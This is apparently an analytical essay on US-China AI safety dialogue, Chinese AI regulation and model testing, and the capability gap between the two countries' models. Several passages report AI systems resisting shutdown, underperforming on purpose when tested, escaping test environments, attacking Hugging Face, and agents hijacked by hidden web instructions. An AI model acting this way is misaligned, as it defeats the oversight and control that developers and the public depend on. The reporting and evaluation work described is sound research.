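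| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Techniques that improve performance; secrets about weapons or cyber defenses | Higher |

Verification suits cooperation because it mostly confirms what someone has already claimed. Proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't teach anyone to train a better model. A rival might hide a back door in a jointly developed verification system, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. American and Soviet scientists did comparable verification work in 1988, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Protocols also suit cooperation because they codify common knowledge. Chinese companies have pushed through international telecommunications standards that benefited them, but Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception.

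The rating for evaluations complicates Singer's proposal, which would begin with one of the harder areas. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperating on evaluations, and they see little danger in sharing tests for false or biased answers. But Washington is more worried about pathogens and cyberattacks, and the tests for those are the most sensitive. The ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements, and the group did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation.

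Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, are more optimistic. They include risk evaluations among the "areas of mutual interest," and write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing many of the results often has "little to no competitive cost." Contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba, so interest in cooperation extends well beyond think tanks. Still, people who attend a conference on AI safety probably favor cooperation more than their employers do. The claim about competitive cost also seems too confident for tests of weapons-related abilities.

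Some useful cooperation would barely involve AI models. Bengio and colleagues recommend screening synthetic DNA orders worldwide, which would make it harder to build a pathogen whichever model someone had consulted. This would teach Chinese companies nothing about training AI.

How much a shared test would help China also depends on what Chinese researchers already know. In 2017 they became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers, and Singer notes that a Shanghai laboratory's tests for extreme risks have produced results similar to Anthropic's. This weakens both the hawks' objection and the case for cooperation, because Americans would be sharing less that is new. If Chinese companies know how to test for dangerous abilities and mostly choose not to, American experts can't provide the regulator or customer needed to make them do it.

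### Talks as a source of intelligence

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also reports a more hawkish reason to talk, from Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. At an Asia Society event in July, Chu said that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. In Chu's view, refusing to talk would make it harder for Americans to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

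Sheehan makes a gentler version of the argument. Americans can't take a Chinese official's word that Beijing treats some risk "very seriously," but in the course of a dialogue they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and tried to build guardrails.

Chinese participants would learn about the United States in the same way, and the country with the better technology has more to lose. But American companies already publish a great deal about their safety methods, while Americans know much less about how Chinese officials think about these risks. The exchange could therefore favor Washington if Beijing sends knowledgeable people. The diplomats it sent to Geneva could not have revealed much about AI models. Knight and Singer propose involving researchers from institutions such as Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, who have technical knowledge and are close to the government.

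Chu's point about exploiting vulnerabilities fits badly with the rest of the proposal. If American officials used something they learned in a safety meeting to attack a Chinese system, Beijing would have good reason to stop sending experts. By raising the idea in public, Chu may already have made Beijing a little more careful about whom it sends.

### The price of a meeting

The hawks expect Beijing to use talks to bargain for technology, and it did bring up export controls in Geneva. Xiao, a scholar rather than a negotiator, doesn't ask for chips, but says both governments could help the dialogue by avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before it and by toning down the language of rivalry. Xiao also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. If the group met every three months and Washington held back new restrictions for a month before each meeting,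 it could not issue any for four months of every year.

Sheehan would refuse such trades because making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that does it half-heartedly, as a concession to a foreign rival, will not do it well. If Chinese officials only want to bargain, Sheehan would walk away.

That is a sensible rule, but it may be hard to follow. Officials who have spent more than a year on a single statement, as Sullivan did with the nuclear pledge, will want to protect the dialogue that produced it. Each time, delaying a chip rule by a few weeks will seem harmless. Washington could reduce the temptation by giving the people who run the talks no authority over export controls.

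## What China does about AI safety at home

Narrow cooperation makes sense only if Chinese officials worry about some of the same dangers as Americans. This is hard to judge because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," and officials use it for risks as different as a chatbot insulting the Communist Party and a model helping someone make a pathogen. Many Chinese documents on AI safety cover both kinds of risk.

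### Rules that companies must follow

China's main binding rules on AI services are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must stop it from producing content that violates "core socialist values" or incites people to overthrow the government. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also assess the chatbot's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, including political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, but not biological weapons or loss of human control.

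The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. The exemption is reasonable for controlling what citizens read, but it leaves a large gap in preventing disasters, because a model can do damage before it is released. For example, one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. The rules also do little about foreigners who download a Chinese open-weight model and run it outside China.

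Newer rules cover behavior as well as content. A regulation on humanlike AI bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that studies and promotes AI safety. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator helped issue guidelines on AI agents. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the dangers. That probably refers to an agent deleting a company's files, for example, rather than a machine takeover, but a developer would need some of the same tools to stop either.

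Chinese courts may add some pressure. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes providers of AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, though, developers and providers of more autonomous systems owe their users more care.

### The national framework

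Catastrophic risk gets much more attention in the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee, TC260, has published a version every September since 2024 under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, writing about the second version for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), noted that it was not binding but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

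In the 2024 version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. In *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee describes some of these dangers as already present. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and calls for research on shared norms for "catastrophic risks."

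The same catalog of risks includes invented facts, biased algorithms, badly labeled training data and models that output illegal information, a category that in China covers a good deal of political speech. TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" and lists export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off Chinese developers' supply of chips and software. Americans tend to treat chips and safety as separate subjects, so a Chinese official who raises chips at a safety meeting looks evasive to them, though the official may just be following the national safety framework.

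Sheehan and Singer's prediction has proved fairly accurate. The guidelines on agents appeared eight months after TC260 adopted its principle on loss of control. TC260 has also proposed eight standards for agents and wants six of them within a year or two. These mostly concern data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread between systems, though the committee's report also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy. However, companies can ignore the AI Safety Governance Framework's warnings about self-replication without breaking any rule. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggested that annual updates to the framework let the regulator keep its influence without passing new laws.

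### A network instead of an institute

China has a loose network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, rather than a single government body for evaluating AI models like the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its members include Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. In 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

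The association cannot order companies to do anything, and its future is uncertain. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led international body, to replace it as China's main organization for AI safety work abroad. Knight and Singer, who want American experts to meet the association's members, concede in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* that China lacks infrastructure like America's for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. Separate laboratories and think tanks do most of the testing. One of them, the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

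### The Shanghai AI Lab evaluation

The best-known Chinese tests come from Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, covers 18 models and seven areas of risk. Eight of the models were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Nine were American and one was French.

For each danger, the researchers considered where someone might use a model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities the harm would require. They drew a red line at outcomes nobody should tolerate and a yellow line at early warning signs. A developer can release a model in the green zone and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should stop developing or deploying it until the danger is under control.

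| Risk area | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Whether models could break into servers to find a hidden file, or turn a software flaw into a working attack | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and whether they knew hazardous information and refused to share it | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Whether models could change the opinions of people and other models in conversation | Most yellow |
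| Deception and scheming | Whether models lied under pressure or did badly on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether models secretly pursued a different goal while developing AI | All green |
| Self-replication | Whether an agent could set up a working copy of itself on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Whether groups of agents cooperated in fraud | No zone assigned |

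No model crossed a red line. The lab could not show that most models were below the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and it thought it needed a more detailed study of how an attack would work before claiming more. This is a weaker claim than Knight and Singer's statement that the lab "identified biological and chemical risks in most models."

The reassuring results are also out of date. Shanghai AI Lab stopped adding models on July 10, 2025, and most of the American models it tested were mid-range versions, such as Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini. It found that newer models were scoring worse on safety in cyber offense, persuasion and collusion. A year later, OpenAI's agents carried out roughly the kind of cyberattack on Hugging Face that the lab had been testing for.

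The tests' subjects matter more to the dispute over talking to Beijing. American AI companies test for most of the same dangers, and none of the tasks in the table checks whether a model criticizes the Communist Party, so this work is hard to explain as disguised censorship. But a research institute set the red lines, and no Chinese regulator has made them compulsory.

### Newer tests

Chinese testing has expanded since then. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have built another set of tests for frontier risks, which they present in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients for a loss of human control were already present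 and measurable.

Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI isn't a neutral observer, because it wants Chinese safety work to grow and helped write the framework that Shanghai AI Lab used. But it probably wouldn't headline these findings if it were trying to make China look responsible.

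Foreign testers have found problems too. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Both the US and China have now built models that escape controlled tests.

### What developers publish before release

Chinese developers have mostly released models without showing that they checked them for serious dangers. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a published safety report. In an earlier column, Thorbecke used a more generous measure from Concordia AI, by which five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported some safety results alongside at least one release in the past year.

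American companies started much earlier. OpenAI published a system card, a detailed account of GPT-4's dangers, in March 2023, and the other leading American developers now usually do something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve developers that had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. These company policies typically say which abilities would be too dangerous and what the developer would do about them, including when it would pause. California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. American developers therefore face a firmer legal duty than Chinese ones to publish about catastrophic risk, at least in California, even though China regulates chatbots far more heavily.

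In the fall of 2026 Chinese companies began to catch up on safety. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with tests by independent evaluators, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. Alibaba kept the strongest version of its latest model closed, though it may also have had commercial reasons.

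Z.ai has also worked with Concordia AI on a guide to releasing open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary safeguards, such as blocking an abusive customer, stop working once people have downloaded a model, so the guide concludes that developers of open-weight models should set stricter triggers for pre-release testing than developers of closed ones.

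This is sensible advice, and a Chinese company helped write it. But Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. They promise to add it if the evidence changes. The omission seems slightly inconsistent with their starting point. If a developer discovered after release that its model tended to resist shutdown, it could withdraw a closed model, but copies of an open one would keep running.

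Outsiders can check published safety tests, but Chinese companies have published very little for them to check. Publishing a safety report doesn't make a model safe, though. OpenAI's agents escaped even though the company has one of the longest publishing records in the industry.

### What officials said in 2026

At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control." He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept," a phrase Beijing uses for American export controls.

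That month's incident at Hugging Face gave Chinese commentators a chance to combine the two themes. Zhong (2026) published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?") on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the earth into paper clips, reports a growing view that loss of control is a "real" risk, and then blames the United States, whose market-led policy supposedly pays too little attention to safety.

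On September 13, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), Chen put social stability first and worried about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare." Cyber threats came second, and the essay did not mention human extinction. AsiaOne reported that Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. The foreign ministry had already dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering."

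One would expect these priorities from the head of an intelligence service, and Chen's American counterpart might well rank the dangers similarly. They still matter for cooperation, because Washington has no interest in helping Beijing police what Chinese people believe. And if the cyber threat comes from American models, Chen is describing a threat from an adversary more than a danger both countries share.

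The US and China still share some interests. In early September Calif, a small Californian company, showed how an attacker could use AI tools to take over an account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app, within seconds. The victim would see only an incoming call from a contact. Calif told Tencent, which quickly fixed the flaws, so the two private companies dealt with the problem without a government agreement.

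In November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. One of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, said AI safety was "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone." If the standards cover development as well as public use, they could fill the gap in the Interim Measures. But the government put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it.

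### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") (Qing, 2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion," AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

*Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that the essay may express the journal's view rather than a change in policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. It adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

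The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing raises it after discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and later accuses "individual countries" of splitting the AI supply chain with export controls. Because a broad agreement is unlikely soon, Qing would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Someone who really expected AI to threaten human survival might call for faster action.

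The essay could have been a diplomatic signal, since it appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. But diplomacy alone doesn't explain very well why it ran in *Qiushi*, which is written in Chinese, mainly for party officials, or why Qiushi's website ran the passage again on November 27, after the summit, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?").

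### Control, diplomacy or concern

Hawks can point out that Beijing's rules on political content are binding, while following most of its warnings about catastrophe is voluntary. Chinese commentators also bring up runaway AI when an American company has an accident, but Chinese diplomats complain of fearmongering when Americans suggest slowing down. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It calls key parts of the official idea of safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies."

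Supporters of engagement think the Chinese government has learned to regulate AI on one subject and is slowly extending that regulation to others. An agency that can make companies test a chatbot for 31 risks could add biological weapons to the list. Thorbecke thinks the party's obsession with control even helps, because the party has little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten its power.

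That argument works well for AI that gets out of hand inside China. It works less well for the danger Americans have most reason to fear from Chinese models, which is that a criminal or terrorist elsewhere downloads one. At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the threat these models pose. A cyberattack in Ohio with a Chinese model would not weaken the party's hold on China. Beijing knows about the problem, since TC260 warns that people can strip the safeguards from open models, but it has less interest in solving it than in preventing AI from getting out of hand at home.

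Chinese concern about loss of control looks real, but it often ranks below other priorities. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The Ministry of State Security showed similar priorities in the spring of 2026, when Chinese users rushed to install an AI agent called OpenClaw. The ministry issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," which warned that the agent could spread misinformation, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. China's cybersecurity emergency team had already warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. These agencies can evidently react quickly to a new kind of AI, at least when the danger is familiar.

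### Closed doors and suspicion of talks

In July 2026, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the commission's first such trip in seven years. Officials and think tank experts met them, but some of China's leading technology companies would not. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the companies' refusal "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

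The refusal is weak evidence about safety. The visitors wanted to discuss economic security and biotechnology as well as AI, and they arrived as Washington was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. A Chinese executive had little to gain from helping them write a report that Congress might use to justify new restrictions. American companies might be just as reluctant to receive a delegation from China's legislature. The refusal does support the narrower complaint that Americans have few ways to find out what Chinese developers do before a release, and it makes the new system cards more valuable.

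Yuyuan Tantian's warning about containment is more serious and has some basis, since Amodei and McGuire want to slow China down as well as talk to it. But the warning doesn't mean that Beijing thinks AI is harmless. A government could fear both the technology and that a rival will use safety as an excuse to hold it back.

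## How far Chinese AI trails American AI

Chang says the Chinese are "very close behind us," and McGuire puts the capability gap at eight months. McGuire's figure matches the best-documented official estimate. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's new open-weight model, V4 Pro, and concluded that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

### Turning test scores into months

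CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five areas: cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Six of the nine show the pattern. OpenAI makes GPT-5.5, and Anthropic makes Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
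| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High school contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

A simple average of these scores would mislead, because every strong model gets close to full marks on the easier tests. CAISI instead uses a version of item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

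*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five areas equal weight. It scores ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. If V4 Pro solves a type of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. But if V4 Pro solves a task nine times out of ten, GPT-5.5 can do only slightly better, which is why the mathematics scores look so close.

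The last step is to find an older American model about as capable as V4 Pro. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. So "eight months behind" means that China has matched American technology that was about eight months old. Chinese developers could take more or less time than that to match GPT-5.5, depending on how quickly they improve.

V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old in DeepSeek's own results. CAISI's results differ mostly because it used different tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included two non-public tests, PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2, which developers can't easily train a model on. But CAISI gives a fifth of the weight to abstract reasoning, which only one of its nine benchmarks measures, and V4 Pro did badly on that benchmark. CAISI also has a stake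 in the outcome, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI."

However, an independent estimate by Epoch AI is close to CAISI's. The group combined many benchmarks into an index and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months or longer than 14, and every model at the frontier was American.

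CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. This advantage is modest, and smaller than the reputation of Chinese models would suggest.

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro did not cover security, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the security of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and of other models including V4 Pro. None of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent. It seemed to resist custom-made attacks better than the other open-weight models, but less well than closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose.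 It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These results are for the model as Z.ai released it, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3

Over the summer of 2026 the gap seemed to be closing. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

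Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leading model, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), and cost about a third as much per task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to 12 months that American policymakers had relied on "may have collapsed." Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI," according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* more cautiously estimated that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

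A week after the announcement, American and British government testers published their own results for hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models could run any code an attacker chose in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

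Kimi K3 was near the top on general benchmarks but far from it on one of the abilities that most worry governments. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* that the model was less of a surprise than it looked. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. It was also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A developer can leap ahead by building a much bigger model, but can't afford to do that every few months.

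### The gap since October

By December no Chinese model was in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese models had 47. The gap had been four points in January, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese Models All Fall Out of the Top 10: Has the US-China AI Gap Widened Again?").

The gap on Artificial Analysis's index grew from four points to 18, partly because the test changed in between. Since late October the index has given 60 percent of its weight to non-public questions and 55 percent to complex tasks for agents, and Chinese models are weaker at both. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?") that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. The jump from three points in July to 12 reflects both the new test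 and the American models released in between. The change of test doesn't explain the later growth from 12 to 18, which came in little more than a month as the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one.

Qi thinks the new test is fairer because people increasingly want models that can work alone on hard problems for a long time. CAISI's spring results support this, since V4 Pro fell furthest behind on much the same kinds of task before Artificial Analysis changed its test.

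The Chinese price advantage has mostly gone too. In July GLM-5.2 cost 32 cents per task on the index. Its successor, GLM-5.4, costs $5.08, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 15 points higher and costs $1.01. Chinese developers improved their models over this period, but American developers have been releasing stronger models faster. Huxiu thinks Chinese developers still lead in video generation and in small models that run on phones.

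Qi and Huxiu both emphasize that American companies now use their own models to build the next ones. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. If this speeds up research, the country with the better models will tend to pull further ahead. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) points to chip shortages and a crackdown on distillation, and says the lag may reach nine months. These explanations could all be partly right, and one autumn is too short to separate their effects.

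### Why the estimates differ so much

Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in April, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small percentage can hide a large difference, so these figures don't rule out a lag of eight months.

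The gap between two of CAISI's ratings can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage, because only the difference in points matters. V4 Pro's 800 is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1,260, but adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink that gap to 20 percent without changing any model's odds of solving anything. Percentages of correct answers can also mislead, because models bunch together near 100. V4 Pro was 3 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics test in the table and 39 behind on the hacking test.

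A gap measured in months is easier to interpret than one measured in index points, but it can mislead when progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap on its index was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took about eight months to cover. The same eight points can therefore represent four months of progress at the frontier or eight months of progress at OpenAI.

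All these comparisons also leave out models that nobody outside a company can use. A commenter in the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* points out that Anthropic already had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, whereas Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If *m* is the lag between public releases, and American and Chinese developers keep a finished model to themselves for *u* and *c* months, the lag between finished models is

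*m* + *u* − *c*.

Anthropic first let outsiders use a preview of Mythos in April, so *u* was about two months. With a public lag of eight months and a *c* of half a month, the real lag would be nine and a half months. This is only an illustration, because outsiders know little about what either country's companies are holding back, and the companies may never release some models.

Which lag matters depends on the worry. If AI speeds up AI research, the models companies use internally matter most, and the American lead in those is probably larger than public tests suggest. For misuse, the models people can get hold of matter most. CAISI measured the hacking skills of American models with some of their safeguards switched off, but a criminal who buys access to one gets it with the safeguards on. That criminal could instead download a weaker Chinese model and remove its safeguards. The practical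 gap could then be much smaller than eight months, or the Chinese model might even be more useful.

### Beyond the best model

Each country leads in several respects.

| Dimension | Leader | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | United States | 65 points to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, December 2026 |
| Open-weight models | China | The top three on the same index in April 2026 |
| Notable new models | United States | 50 to 30 |
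| Most influential research papers | China | 41 percent of the world's total |
| Where leading researchers work | United States | 42 percent to 28 percent in 2022 |
| Electricity generation | China | About 10,000 terawatt-hours to 4,400 in 2024 |
| Industrial robots installed | China | About 295,000 to 34,000 in 2024 |
| Military use | Probably the United States | No reliable public count |

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists models from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek as the three best open-weight models in April, and CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best in the world when it came out. But leading American companies could release better open-weight models and choose not to, for commercial and safety reasons, so China's lead here reflects business strategy more than ability.

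The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers who published at a leading AI conference and found that nearly half of the top researchers had earned their first degree in China, compared with 18 percent in the United States. America leads in talent because many of these researchers move there and stay. It could lose that lead through its own immigration policy, even if China did not improve.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which is a lasting advantage if power limits how many data centers a country can run. Because China is currently short of chips rather than power, much of this advantage is going unused.

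It is harder to judge which country uses AI more. The German broadcaster DW describes open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi as widely deployed in Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices. *Red Lines*, the Center for a New American Security's report on Chinese AI, adds manufacturing, energy and cars, and attributes much of the spread to prices as low as one-seventeenth of those for comparable American models. China is also far ahead in factory robots, though many of them follow fixed programs and use little modern AI. American companies earn much more from selling AI, which suggests that the United States leads in offices and software, but revenue can understate how much a country uses cheap or free models. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that China leads in factories and the United States leads in paid services.

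The evidence on military use is even weaker. *Red Lines* argues that Chinese models are already good enough to help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that their power consumption and slow responses have prevented wide deployment. It relies partly on a software engineering benchmark, where leading Chinese models scored 5 to 10 points below American ones. Fixing software bugs is a very indirect test of usefulness in a war. An army can take years to adopt a new tool, so a lead of eight months in models may make little difference if the other side trains its officers better.

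### Could anyone else come first?

No country besides the United States and China has a developer close to the frontier. The usual candidate is France's Mistral. In May 2025 Epoch AI's index gave Mistral Medium 3 a score of 135, compared with 139 for Alibaba's best model and 147 for OpenAI's. Britain has a partial claim through London-based Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch AI lists under both Britain and the United States, but DeepMind's American parent company owns it and pays for its computing power.

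Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic's best model leads OpenAI's and Google's by three points and the best Chinese models by 18, so Anthropic has much more reason to worry about losing first place to OpenAI or Google than to a Chinese company. This supports Thorbecke's suspicion that American AI companies feel the most pressure from one another.

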